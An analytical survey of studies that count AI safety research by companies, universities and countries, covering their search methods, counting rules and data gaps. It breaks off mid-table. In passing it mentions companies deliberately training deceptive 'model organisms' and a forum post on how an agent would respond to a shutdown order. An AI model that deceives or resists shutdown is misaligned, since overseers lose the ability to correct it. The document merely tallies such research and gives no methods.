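Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, collected papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They wanted to help funders avoid paying for research that companies would do anyway. They covered "safe AI development", meaning technical work on building AI systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents. This definition excludes fairness, policy and the repair of systems already in use. It also includes only part of some topics. For example, it covers research on removing dangerous biology knowledge from a model, but not a DeepMind paper on removing individual people's data.

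They looked through the three companies' websites for links to papers, and used a program to search arXiv for papers with safety-related words in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They then read the titles and abstracts and put each paper in the single category that fitted best.

The first version of the study, published by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), had 61 papers. The team later discovered that its code had wrongly excluded some arXiv papers, and the corrected version of September 2024 has 80. IAPS's summary page, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, still describes the 61-paper version.

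| Approach | Papers | Change Delaney and colleagues expected |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | No large fall |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | No large fall |
| Robustness | 10 | No large fall |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | No large fall |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Some growth |
| Honest AI | 3 | Some growth |
| Safety by design | 2 | Little |
| Unlearning | 2 | Some growth |
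| Model organisms | 1 | Little |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Little |
| Control | 0 | Some growth |

The largest category is also the vaguest. It includes training on people's ratings of a model's answers, which companies use to make chatbots more helpful, and speculative ideas such as having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to favour research like the former because it brings benefits sooner. They also acknowledge that safety research is not clearly separate from research that makes models more capable.

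### What the search missed

Stein-Perlman (2024) linked to the study in *IAPS*, a LessWrong post. Arthur Conmy of DeepMind's interpretability team replied that the study's list missed about half of DeepMind's interpretability work. Conmy named three missing papers, two more that would qualify on a looser reading, and two forum posts comparable to "Circuit Updates", a set of Anthropic web notes that the list included.

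One of the study's authors answered that both searches had missed most of these papers because their titles lacked the keywords and DeepMind's website did not link to them. The team declined to add them, since correcting one company's list by hand would make it inconsistent with the other two. The team had counted Anthropic's notes because Anthropic called them a paper on its website, and it preferred to let each company decide what counts as a paper.

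The rule is consistent, but how a company files its work can affect its score. The study credits Anthropic with 12 of 17 interpretability papers, and suggests that the topic's popularity may owe more to Anthropic's history than to incentives that all companies share. The 17 is probably left over from the first version, since the category now has 19 papers. If Anthropic still has 12, it wrote 63% of the category. Adding Conmy's seven items would cut that to 46%, and interpretability would look much less like one company's speciality.

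The zero for multi-agent safety, which concerns risks from AI systems interacting with one another, has a similar cause. DeepMind has a Game Theory and Multi-Agent team, and its researchers built Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation between AI systems. Delaney and colleagues knew of this work, but their search rules excluded it, in some cases because the first author worked elsewhere and in others because the title had none of the words they searched for. They say that the zero understates what companies do.

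### What companies have reason to study

Companies don't publish all their research, so Delaney and colleagues also asked which topics companies have an incentive to work on. They considered a company's reputation, present or likely regulation, and whether the research would make its products more useful. They left out the values of staff and founders, although the founders of all three companies were motivated partly by a wish to reduce the risks of AI. They were unsure how these values would affect the choice of topic, and thought profit might matter more as the sums of money grew.

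Human feedback does well on all three counts, but model organisms do badly. A company that deliberately trains a deceptive model may alarm the public and give regulators evidence for new rules. It may also find it harder to defend itself in court, because it knew how its products could fail. Work on multi-agent safety suffers because it is hard to assign blame when several companies' systems cause an accident together. Safety by design, which would replace current training methods with something safer in principle, is too distant a prospect for most businesses. Delaney and colleagues concluded that the last three topics might progress slowly unless governments, charities or universities supported them.

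They were more hopeful about control, which also had no papers, because they saw no conflict between it and companies' interests. A reader on LessWrong asked why control was not on the list of neglected topics, given that the analysis had found hardly any incentive to pursue it, but nobody in the thread answered.

It is easy to find an incentive that explains paper counts once they are known, so the forecasts are a better test of the analysis. The forecast about model organisms has held up poorly. Anthropic's alignment blog has since published several posts about models that its researchers or others trained to misbehave. Delaney and colleagues had noted that Anthropic pioneered the approach and might continue with it despite its apparent interests, but the forecast has little content if it exempts the company most involved.

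### Five companies and six universities

Strauss and colleagues used a much broader definition that covers the whole life of an AI product, including privacy, bias, policy, and the effects of chatbots on their users. Their dataset has 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, of which 1,178 are about safety and reliability. About half of the papers matched a search for words such as "risk", "testing" and "control", and an OpenAI model then rejected most of those. The paper identifies the model as o3-mini, o4-mini and 4o-mini in different places, and gives no error rates.

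Its sample table is easy to misread:

| | Universities | Companies | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and reliability | 795 | 383 | 1,178 |
| Row labelled "All Generative AI" | 6,104 | 2,157 | 8,261 |
| Sum of the two rows | 6,899 | 2,540 | 9,439 |

The row labelled "all" leaves out the safety papers, since the totals otherwise don't add up to the dataset's 9,439 papers. Safety therefore makes up 15% of the companies' papers, rather than the 18% that a literal reading of the label gives, and 11.5% of the universities' papers, rather than 13%. These totals also appear to use whole counting, so a paper by authors at Stanford and Berkeley may count twice.

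Fractional counting removes that problem. It credits the universities with 3,578 papers, 438 (12%) of them on safety, and the companies with 1,527 papers, 255 (17%) of them on safety. By this measure, companies put a larger share of their published research into safety than universities do.

The companies wrote 30% of the papers and received 60% of the citations. Their papers average 78 citations each, compared with 22 for the rest. OpenAI's papers average 278 citations and Anthropic's 131, but Microsoft's average only 32, about the same as the University of Washington's 30. In safety research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations than any of the universities, but only Google DeepMind, which Strauss and colleagues count together with the rest of Google, has more safety papers than every university.

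Citations to company papers partly reflect the popularity of company products. A researcher who runs an experiment on a well-known model will usually cite the paper that introduced it, whether or not that paper influenced the experiment. Strauss and colleagues found that the companies' choice of topics doesn't explain their lead, because a company paper still had about 4.5 times the odds of being among the 1% most cited after they controlled for topic.

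The six universities are Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington. Strauss and colleagues say they chose them for their significant contributions to the field, but don't explain why they stopped at six or included only American ones. The choice affects any comparison of totals, because adding another university, such as Oxford, Toronto or Tsinghua, would raise the academic total. Comparisons between single institutions are safer. Strauss and colleagues also write that corporations carry out the "vast preponderance" of AI research, but in their data the six universities published more than twice as much as the five companies.

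Its finding that published research declined between 2023 and 2024 is also doubtful because Strauss and colleagues collected data only up to March 2025, when databases had probably not yet indexed many papers from 2024. The fall was steepest at Google DeepMind, and they suggest that the company was withholding results from competitors and turning towards products. But they also found notable declines at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Washington, which don't sell chatbots. Both explanations may be partly right, and the declines at the universities give a rough idea of how much of the fall is due to indexing delay.

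### The finding that 4% of papers address deployment risks

Strauss and colleagues claim that only 4% of company papers deal with high-risk areas of deployment, such as medicine, finance, persuasion and misinformation, compared with 6% of university papers. They counted papers whose titles or abstracts contained certain keywords.

| Area | University papers | Company papers | Share that are safety papers (both groups) |
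|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 26% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 38% |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 | 55% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 18% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 85% |
| Effects on behaviour | 16 | 6 | 38% |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 28% |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 94% |

The 4% is 67 papers divided by all 1,527 company papers, most of which have nothing to do with safety. As a share of the companies' safety research, the figure would be considerably higher. If the proportions in the last column hold for both companies and universities, about 32 of the 255 company safety papers (12%) deal with these areas, compared with about 82 of the universities' 438 (19%). Both estimates are slightly too high because papers that match two areas count twice. The companies' estimated share is less alarming than 4%, though still lower than the universities'.

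The keywords also affect the result. The medical keywords are "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so a paper about chatbots that give medical advice to patients could easily match none of them. The companies published far fewer papers than the universities overall, but almost as many on accuracy, which covers hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and coding errors. Their output is thinnest on medicine and misinformation, where the universities wrote about six times as much.

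Strauss and colleagues attribute companies' limited research on deployed models to commercial and ideological motives. A company that studied how its chatbot encourages dependence might produce evidence for people who are suing it, and the paper cites lawsuits over self-harm among teenagers who used Character.ai's chatbots. In their view, alignment and evaluation research was also shaped by people worried about existential risk, who locate the danger in the model itself and so see research on how businesses deploy models as less urgent. They think this outlook spread from companies to universities through centres such as Berkeley's CHAI.

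Paper counts can't show which of these motives is at work, or whether either is. The universities' 6% weakens the commercial explanation in particular, since universities don't sell chatbots and still published little on these subjects. The paper also gives a third explanation, which fits both groups better. Only the companies have records of how people use their products, so academics can't do much of this research, while the companies have reasons not to publish it. If so, lack of access to data is the main obstacle for universities, which supports the paper's recommendation that companies give outside researchers structured access to these records.

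Strauss and colleagues found that companies publish much more on alignment and testing than on any other safety topic, and Delaney and colleagues found a similar pattern. Strauss and colleagues took part of their data on Anthropic and OpenAI from Delaney and colleagues' collection, so the similarity is weaker confirmation than independent data would provide.

### Anthropic's missing blog

A smaller study, posted on LessWrong, estimated what share of each company's output is about safety. Its author collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from DeepMind's publications index. The OpenAI posts go back to 2016 and the Anthropic ones to 2021, but DeepMind's index begins in 2023. The author used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to estimate from each title the probability that the item was about safety, capabilities or something else, then fitted a curve to each company's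 safety share over time.

OpenAI's share rose, DeepMind's rose slightly, and Anthropic's fell steadily. The author concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company dated mostly from 2023.

A commenter then pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on its separate alignment blog, which the program had not searched. The commenter had Claude list some of them, and it gave 15 examples, including an announcement of a fellowship programme. This is a large omission from a set of 86. For example, if the program had found 30 Anthropic posts from one year, 10 of them on safety, adding 14 missing safety posts would raise the safety share from 33% to 55%. The author agreed to add the blog in a second version.

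Anthropic may have published less about safety on its main site because it could publish that work elsewhere. The decline could also be real, and nobody can tell until someone repeats the count. Relying on titles is a further weakness, since those of two missing posts, "Putting up Bumpers" and "Subliminal Learning", would give a classifier little information about their subject.

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, which includes blog posts as well as papers, lists 21 outputs under Anthropic, 14 under Google DeepMind, 13 under OpenAI and 6 under Meta. These counts don't measure shares, but they don't suggest that Anthropic had fallen behind. The compilers warn that they used only public information and mostly found work on problems that researchers already know how to write papers about.

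### The research that nobody outside sees

Other commenters thought the comparison would be flawed even with a better program. DeepMind publishes a great deal of science unrelated to chatbots, which lowers the share of its papers that are about safety, regardless of how it treats its most advanced models. A more basic problem is that companies publish little of the research that makes those models more capable. One commenter said the important question was what fraction of the work on such models goes to safety, and that outsiders would need private data to answer it. The author had expected successful results to come out after about six months, but the commenter replied that the leading companies hardly ever release them.

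Suppose a company completes 20 safety projects and 80 capability projects in a year, and publishes 16 of the safety projects and 8 of the capability projects. Safety is then 67% of its published research but only 20% of the research it completed. If the company publishes 16 capability projects the next year, perhaps to advertise a new product, the safety share of its publications drops to 50%, even though its researchers are working on the same mix of projects. The LessWrong count mentions a possibility of this kind for Anthropic, whose product teams had become more vocal.

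There is good evidence that AI companies withhold more information than they used to. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reported in February 2024 that leading AI firms were asking employees to keep results secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) described the industry as withholding key information. The institute's 2026 index found that companies increasingly conceal their models' training code, dataset sizes and parameter counts, and that the most capable systems are the least transparent.

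Companies also keep some safety research private, for reasons Delaney and colleagues describe. A method that makes a model safer may also make it more useful, so the company may want to hide it from competitors. A paper on how a company defends its model could help people get past those defences. Some results stay private because nobody wants to write the paper.

These reasons for not publishing apply to some topics more than others, so publication counts distort comparisons between topics as well as totals. Publishing interpretability research causes few problems, while research on robustness to attacks is more sensitive. If a company finished 20 projects on each topic but published 18 on interpretability and only six on robustness, it would appear three times as interested in interpretability. Delaney and colleagues therefore think companies neglect robustness less than their 10 papers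 on it suggest.

Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, which are public, and Delaney and colleagues left out anything companies had not released as a paper. Both studies therefore probably understate the amount of evaluation work.

### Companies that publish nothing

In a 2026 bioRxiv preprint, John Ioannidis, who studies research practices at Stanford, and his colleagues examined whether AI start-ups in general lack peer-reviewed research. In 2015, Ioannidis had been the first to draw public attention to this gap at Theranos, a blood-testing company whose fraud came to light later. 许 (2026) described the preprint's results in the newspaper China Science Daily, in an article titled *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* ("More than half of AI start-ups have never published a research paper").

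One study covered all 317 private AI companies that were worth more than a billion dollars at some point between 1998 and 2025. It counted journal articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints whose first or corresponding author worked for one of the companies. It found 2,077 publications, including 688 preprints. More than half of the companies had none. The top 5%, about 16 companies, received over 90% of the citations, and OpenAI alone received nearly 40%. Together, the companies produced about 0.1% of the AI papers published in 2025.

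This doesn't clearly contradict Strauss and colleagues, whose companies wrote 30% of the papers. Ioannidis and colleagues studied private companies, which excludes Google, Meta and Microsoft because they are listed on the stock market. They also compared their companies with the whole world's output, while Strauss and colleagues compared theirs with six universities. Many of the 317 companies sell applications of AI and may do no research that would interest a scientific journal.

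The authorship rule also makes a large difference. Only eight of OpenAI's approximately 4,500 employees had published five or more qualifying papers, but the total includes sales staff and lawyers, and a researcher who was the third author of 20 papers would not be among the eight. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, pointed out that start-ups often announce results in blog posts and technical reports, which the study did not track. Ghosh thinks the place of publication matters less than whether a company releases enough code, data or model weights for others to check its claims.

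Ioannidis's objection applies especially to safety, although the study doesn't separate safety papers from others. If a company says its product is safe but publishes nothing, outsiders can't test the claim. Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas gave a reason not to expect much improvement. Drug companies can publish a discovery and still profit from it because they hold a patent, but AI companies gain little by disclosing technical advances.

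### What a company's list can show

A company's publications show the minimum amount of safety research it has done. If Anthropic has published 12 interpretability papers, its staff have done at least that much interpretability research, and other researchers can read and criticise it. The company may have done more than the list shows, so when a topic has no papers, the company may have neglected it, kept the work secret or published papers that are badly indexed. Publication lists are more reliable for following one company over time than for ranking companies, provided the company hasn't opened a new blog or changed what it calls a paper.

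Company size also makes ranking difficult. Stein-Perlman's *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024* argues that a smaller company deserves more credit for the same amount of safety research, but makes no adjustment because size is too hard to measure. It also mostly ignores collaborations, including those with MATS. Delaney and colleagues' rule about first authors on arXiv similarly excluded many joint papers, so a company that supports outside researchers generously would gain little credit in either list. Stein-Perlman adds that the value of a company's research mostly reflects whether good researchers want to work there, rather than how responsibly its managers behave.

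Some assessments use publications as only one kind of evidence. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded companies on 37 indicators in six categories, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). They relied largely on companies' public policies, research and disclosures, and on press reports. The institute campaigns on the dangers of AI, and its chair accused companies of "sprinting toward a cliff" when it released the grades, so readers may want to check the evidence behind them. Unlike a count of papers, a company's grade on the index can fall if it publishes good papers but weakens its safety commitments. A company that did excellent safety work in private would probably score badly on both measures, because the index still depends mostly on public information.

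## Countries, universities and nonprofits

By ETO's count, eight of the ten organisations that publish the most AI safety research are universities or state research institutes, and only two are companies. The current edition of the *Research Almanac* covers English-language articles from 2019 to 2024 and uses ETO's broad definition of safety.

| Organisation | Articles | Average citations | Articles in the most-cited tenth |
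|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon | 646 | 90 | 126 |
| Tsinghua | 588 | 57 | 145 |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | 494 | 51 | 83 |
| MIT | 452 | 74 | 86 |
| Stanford | 445 | 71 | 93 |
| Berkeley | 412 | 84 | 87 |
| Google | 363 | 200 | 119 |
| Georgia Tech | 358 | 53 | under 73 |
| Technical University of Munich | 340 | 28 | under 73 |
| Microsoft | 326 | 100 | 86 |

ETO's tables leave one organization's name blank, but it is almost certainly Google. That entry also heads the list of companies, and ETO named Google among the three biggest producers in the previous edition.

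The ten organisations have at most 4,424 articles between them, about 8% of the total, so no single institution dominates the field. Their order depends partly on how ETO handles names. It does not group divisions under a parent organisation, so an article from "Google Research" may not count towards Google, while the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which runs about a hundred institutes, appears as one organisation.

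After Google and Microsoft, the companies with the most articles are IBM (241), Amazon (194), Tencent (162), Alibaba (125) and Meta (124). The equipment maker Bosch has 93, and Baidu is tenth with 76. OpenAI and Anthropic are not in the top ten, probably because of gaps like those that led Strauss and colleagues to miss Anthropic's papers.

### The leading countries

| Country | Articles | Share of all safety articles | Growth, 2019 to 2024 | Average citations | Articles in the most-cited tenth |
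|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% | 48 | 1,643 |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% | 36 | 916 |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% | 32 | 264 |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 119% | 38 | 313 |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 1,481% | 13 | 100 |
| Canada | 1,486 | 3% | 137% | 40 | 209 |
| Australia | 1,186 | 2% | 177% | 51 | 230 |
| France | 1,159 | 2% | 109% | 32 | under 99 |
| Italy | 1,047 | 2% | 176% | 26 | 100 |
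| Japan | 931 | 2% | 130% | 27 | under 99 |

The United States leads, as it did in CSET's 2022 study of citation clusters, but China is catching up. If output in both countries grew at a steady rate, American organisations published about 1,500 articles in 2019 and 2,500 in 2024, while Chinese organisations published about 460 and 2,100.

American articles average more citations than Chinese ones, but much of the gap is probably due to age. China's output has grown faster, so its articles have had less time to collect citations. ETO picks the most-cited tenth separately for each year, which removes the advantage of older articles, and 14% of each country's articles are in that tenth. India's average is low partly because its articles are also newer, but only 4% of them reach the top tenth.

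### A share that fell too fast

The American share of safety articles was 40% in ETO's first edition, 30% in the next and 21% in the current one. China's share was 12% in all three. Consecutive editions overlap in five of their six years.

| Years covered | All safety articles | American share | American articles | Chinese articles | American share of the most-cited tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
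| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 40% | about 12,000 | about 3,600 | 58% |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 30% | about 13,500 | about 5,400 | 44% |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | 21% | 11,829 | 6,772 | 30% |

The American article counts in the first two rows are estimates, calculated by multiplying ETO's rounded totals by its rounded shares. They are good enough to show that a real decline in American research can't explain the table. If output grew steadily from 2018 to 2023 and 40% of the 2018 articles were American, then about 1,300 of the 13,500 American articles in the second edition date from 2018, leaving 12,200 for 2019 to 2023. ETO now reports only 11,829 for 2019 to 2024, even though that period includes an extra year and ETO's own growth figure puts American output in 2024 two-thirds above that of 2019.

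ETO must therefore have stopped crediting the United States with some articles it had counted before. The classifier is an unlikely cause, since ETO has apparently not retrained it. ETO has replaced the language model inside the AI classifier that runs first, but that change would not affect American papers in particular.

The author affiliations are a more likely explanation. ETO relied mostly on its data suppliers to link authors to organisations and countries until October 2025, when it switched to its own matching software. *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* reports that the switch added over 3.5 million country affiliations across ETO's corpus, but that some publication counts fell because the new software corrected countries and affiliations. ETO built the 2019–2024 edition on the new data.

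If the current figures are right and growth was steady, ETO's growth rates suggest that American organisations had roughly 9,700 articles in 2017–2022 and 10,700 in 2018–2023. The earlier editions reported about 12,000 and 13,500, around a quarter more each time. The same calculation for China gives 3,700 and 5,000, close to the 3,600 and 5,400 that ETO reported earlier. The correction therefore seems to have cut American counts by about a fifth and hardly changed Chinese ones.

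The ranking of organisations changed just as abruptly. In the previous edition, Tsinghua was fifth and the rest of the top ten were American. Now Tsinghua is second, the Chinese Academy of Sciences third and Munich ninth, although the two editions share five of their six years.

ETO's explanation that it corrected errors fits this pattern fairly well, since a general loss of addresses should have lowered the Chinese count too. But ETO dropped Web of Science at about the same time, which removed roughly 7% of the corpus's publications. It checked that the lost publications were spread fairly evenly across regions and fields, though an article could have stayed in the corpus through its arXiv record and still lost the author addresses that Web of Science supplied. If this happened more often to American articles, some of the apparent correction is missing data.

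The October 2025 change can't explain the first drop, from 40% to 30%, because ETO had already published the 30% figure. Between those two editions, the American count rose by about an eighth, while the total rose by half. European articles increased from about 5,700 to 8,100. Articles with no recorded author in the United States, China or Europe increased fastest, from at least 8,700 to at least 18,000. Some of these came from countries such as India, but ETO also includes articles in the total when it doesn't know where their authors work.

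ETO wrote that among top-cited articles, American authors had dropped "a couple percentage points relative to European authors", but in the published figures the American lead over Europe fell from 43 points to 27. ETO may have been comparing the new edition with a recalculated version of the old one, in which case the 40% was already out of date when the 30% was published.

Part of the decline is real if ETO's growth figures are even roughly right. American output grew by 66% over five years, while that of every other country in the table more than doubled. The ratio of American to Chinese articles fell from 3.3 in the first edition to 1.7 in the current one. Based on current growth rates, the ratio for 2017–2022 would have been about 2.6, so faster Chinese growth could account for somewhat more than half of the fall. The rest would come from changes in the data.

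### Articles without a country

ETO can credit an article to a country only if it knows where at least one author works. It counts the other articles in the field's total but leaves them out of the country figures, so every country's share is too low. If 400 of 1,000 articles are American and 200 of the 1,000 have no recorded affiliation, ETO would probably find about 320 American articles and report a share of 32%. Dividing by the 800 articles with a known country would give the right answer, 40%.

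ETO doesn't publish how many safety articles have no country listed. In the whole corpus, which covers every subject, 21% of articles have no author data, and 28% of the organisations have no country listed. The rates for safety articles may be higher or lower.

The country table suggests that many articles have no recorded country. Even if no two countries shared an article, the ten countries listed would account for only 57% of the total. Among the most-cited tenth, about 5,500 articles, the top ten countries account for at most 73%. South Korea, the tenth, has 99 of these articles, so filling the remaining 27% would take at least 15 more countries with about as many each. It is much more likely that many of the remaining articles have no recorded country. If a third of all safety articles had none, the American share of the rest would be about 31%.

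Outsiders could settle much of this by combining two datasets. CSET publishes the classifier's safety labels for OpenAlex works, and COMET has author affiliations for arXiv papers. With both, they could calculate each country's yearly share of the articles with a known country, using the same software for every year.

Comparisons between topics are safer because the same gaps affect them all to some extent. ETO finds Chinese authors on 12% of safety articles, compared with 19% of articles about autonomy and 15% of articles about medical uses of AI. The American shares are 21%, 18% and 21%, respectively. This supports ETO's view that Chinese researchers are less prominent in safety than in other parts of AI, at least among articles in English.

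The restriction to English matters most for China. The Almanac includes only articles with an English title or abstract, and Chinese policies have cut off ETO's access to many Chinese-language sources that earlier versions of its corpus covered. A Chinese team that publishes in a domestic journal may therefore be missing. ETO also warns that special administrative regions, such as Hong Kong, may or may not appear separately from the country they belong to.

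ETO also uses whole counting, so every country on an article gets full credit for it. Shares can therefore add up to more than 100%, and countries whose researchers often work with colleagues abroad do better than they would under fractional counting. If Australians wrote ten articles alone and contributed one author in five to another 100, ETO would credit Australia with 110 articles, while fractional counting would give it 30. International collaboration may help explain why Australian articles have the highest average citations in the table, since a few famous papers with one Australian author each would greatly raise a small country's average.

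### Frontier safety papers from China

Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety and governance, has produced a much narrower count of Chinese research. It found 57 papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). The figures are from the latest edition of Concordia AI's report on the state of AI safety in China, which Gabriel Wagner and Erik Lindblad announced on 14 July 2026 in the organisation's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*.

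Concordia AI described its criteria in an earlier edition, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). A preprint or published paper counts if Chinese authors contributed substantially and it studies frontier models, mainly large models or AI models for scientific research. This excludes many safety papers about smaller models, but Concordia accepted this to keep the dataset clearly defined. It also left out military uses of AI and most of AI security, such as preventing the theft of a model's weights, but included work on attacks that make a model misbehave and on the misuse of AI for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons.

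AI safety and AI security are harder to distinguish in Chinese because the usual term, 人工智能安全, covers both. A keyword search for it would return papers on data security alongside papers on alignment.

By these rules, Chinese researchers released an average of six papers a month over seven months in 2023, and nearly 15 a month over the next six. Fifteen a month is 180 a year, while ETO's figures imply about 2,100 Chinese safety articles in 2024. Most of this twelvefold difference must come from the definitions, since ETO counts work on explainability, bias and robustness in models of every size.

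If Concordia AI has kept the same criteria, monthly output roughly quadrupled between early 2024 and April 2026. Some of that growth may come from researchers changing the models they study. In 2024 Concordia AI found little interpretability research on frontier models, partly because much of the work used smaller models. A team that switched to a large model would be added to the count without changing its subject. The rise from 36 to 57 also compares two single months, and researchers tend to post papers in bursts around conference deadlines.

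Concordia AI also counts research groups. It treats the last two or three names on a paper as "anchor" authors, who probably guided the work, and calls a group "key" if one of its researchers anchored at least three papers in the dataset. In 2024 this gave 11 groups, down from 13 the year before because the criteria were stricter. The 2026 report lists 28, 20 of them at universities. If the threshold is still three papers, some of this increase is simply due to the larger number of papers.

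It isn't always clear which groups are Chinese. The 2024 list included Microsoft Research Asia, which belongs to an American company, and a team at ByteDance whose safety researchers were based in the United States. ETO usually takes an organisation's country from its entry in ROR, the registry of research organisations, so it may assign such papers to a different country.

Few of the groups are independent nonprofits. An essay by Nick Corvino in the newsletter ChinaTalk, cited by EconoTimes, argues that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money" and few full-time posts. Foreign nonprofits must register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner, and funds for temporary projects must pass through the partner's bank account. These constraints would help explain why the groups are concentrated at universities, though nobody seems to have published figures on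 how much independent groups receive.

### Which organisation gets the paper?

Nonprofits are much more visible in the AI Safety Research Tracker, the count of papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Its compilers searched the full text of about 2,300 safety papers, including first-page affiliations and acknowledgments, for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then judged whether each match was an affiliation, an acknowledgment or only a passing mention, and chose the organisation that had led the work. About 600 papers had a confirmed connection to a name on the list.

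The training programme MATS is the lead organisation on 48 papers, the most of any organisation, followed by Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. Companies dominate the ranking when it counts every paper with at least one author at the organisation, with 107 papers for DeepMind, 74 for OpenAI and 51 for Anthropic.

The difference comes from the rules for crediting papers. A company leads a paper only if its own staff led the work, so a single DeepMind co-author among university researchers doesn't count. A fellowship programme counts as the host even if it appears only in the acknowledgments. Company researchers often mentor fellows at programmes such as MATS, so the same paper can count towards DeepMind's total in one ranking and MATS's in the other.

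Suppose that a doctoral student writes a paper with a DeepMind mentor during a MATS fellowship. The student gives a university that isn't on the Tracker's list as an affiliation, and the acknowledgments thank MATS and Open Philanthropy for funding. The credit could go to any of four organisations:

| Rule | Credit |
|---|---|
| Tracker, lead organisation | MATS |
| Tracker, any affiliation | DeepMind |
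| ETO | One article each for the university and DeepMind |
| Fractional counting by author | Half each for the university and DeepMind |
| Riedel and Deibel | A quarter each for the university, DeepMind, MATS and Open Philanthropy |

Each of these is useful for a different purpose. A donor deciding whether to fund MATS would want to know about the fellowship, while someone studying DeepMind's influence on the field would want every paper its staff worked on. But the lead ranking doesn't apply its own criteria entirely consistently. The compilers admit that their model was more lenient with organisations that aren't companies, so it credited Mila with some papers that its members only co-wrote or mentored, but didn't do the same for Anthropic or DeepMind. Mila's second place may therefore be partly due to the model's prompt.

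The ranking also can't be compared directly with ETO's, in which Carnegie Mellon comes first. The Tracker's compilers looked for the organisations and funders that specialise in safety. The roughly 1,700 papers with no connection to their list must come mostly from universities and companies that aren't on it, any of which could have published more than 48 papers.

Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgments of 120 papers, compared with 10 for the next most common philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, and 8 for the Future of Life Institute. The 120 papers are about a fifth of those with a confirmed connection and 5% of all the safety papers. Open Philanthropy probably helped fund more papers than this, because researchers paid by a nonprofit with an Open Philanthropy grant may thank only the nonprofit, or nobody. The compilers also searched only the first part of the acknowledgments,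 and estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations.

Specialist organisations and funders are connected to a shrinking share of these papers. In 2019 the share was 5 of 9 safety papers (56%), and in 2026 it was 150 of 954 (16%). The compilers couldn't retrieve the text of another 45 papers from 2026, whose titles had changed. Nine papers are too few for a reliable baseline, but subtracting the 2026 figures from the totals gives about 450 connected papers out of some 1,350 for 2019 to 2025, or a third. The 2026 share is roughly half that, even though the specialist groups publish more papers than ever.

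The missed affiliations are too few to change this. If the compilers overlooked a tenth of the connected papers in 2026, the share would rise only from 16% to about 17%. An outdated list of organisations would matter more, since new safety organisations appear every year and the compilers would count papers from any they hadn't heard of as outsiders' work. Still, unless the list is missing dozens of such groups, most of the growth since 2019 has come from researchers with no visible tie to the organisations that Riedel and Deibel wrote to in 2020.

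## Why the counts disagree

Published estimates of safety's share of AI research range from 2% to 12.5%, and all of them could be right.

| Share | Safety research | Out of | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | About 45,000 articles, by ETO's broad definition | English-language AI articles worldwide | 2018–2023 |
| 8.3% | 999 papers, by the Tracker's narrow definition | 11,979 papers at ICLR and ICML | 2026 |
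| 12.5% | 1,178 papers, by Strauss and colleagues' broad definition | 9,439 generative AI papers from five companies and six universities | January 2020 to March 2025 |

Safety's 8.3% share of papers at the top conferences is about four times its 2% share of AI research generally, but the two figures cover different periods. The 8.3% is for a single recent year, while ETO's 2% is an average over six years, in most of which the field was much smaller. Over 2019 to 2023, which both datasets cover, the Tracker labels 215 of 22,661 papers (0.9%) as safety research, less than half of ETO's share.

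The share of AI papers that concern safety also depends on whose papers are in the total. In ETO's tables for 2019 to 2024, which use the same definition throughout, safety makes up about 3% of all AI articles, but 1.5% of those with Chinese authors and 4.5% of those with American authors. For Google, Microsoft and Meta together, ETO counts 813 safety articles out of 10,962 on AI, or 7.4%. All three are among the five companies that Strauss and colleagues studied, so choosing leading institutions can by itself more than double the share.

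The rest of the gap between 7.4% and 12.5% probably comes from the restriction to generative AI, the subject of much alignment research, and from a somewhat broader definition. The unit of counting makes less difference. Dividing Strauss and colleagues' papers among institutions by author raises the share only to 13.6%.

### Six works, five definitions

The easiest way to compare definitions is to apply them to the same works. These six are invented, but each is typical of its kind:

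- A fairness audit measures whether a bank's loan software rejects more Black applicants than equally qualified white ones.
- An attack paper presents a new way of altering photographs so that an image classifier mislabels them.
- A human feedback paper trains a language model on people's choices between answers, so that it follows instructions better.
- A research agenda lists open problems in supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors, and reports no results.
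- A governance paper proposes that governments license the developers of the most advanced AI.
- A forum post on agent foundations, available only on the Alignment Forum, analyses how an ideally rational agent would respond to an order to shut down.

In the table, "yes" means the work fits the study's definition of safety research, and a question mark means the definition's wording leaves this unclear. "Ethics" means the study would keep the work but classify it under AI ethics.

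| Work | Riedel and Deibel | ETO | Tracker | Strauss and colleagues | Roytburg and Miller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness audit | No | Yes | No | Yes | Ethics |
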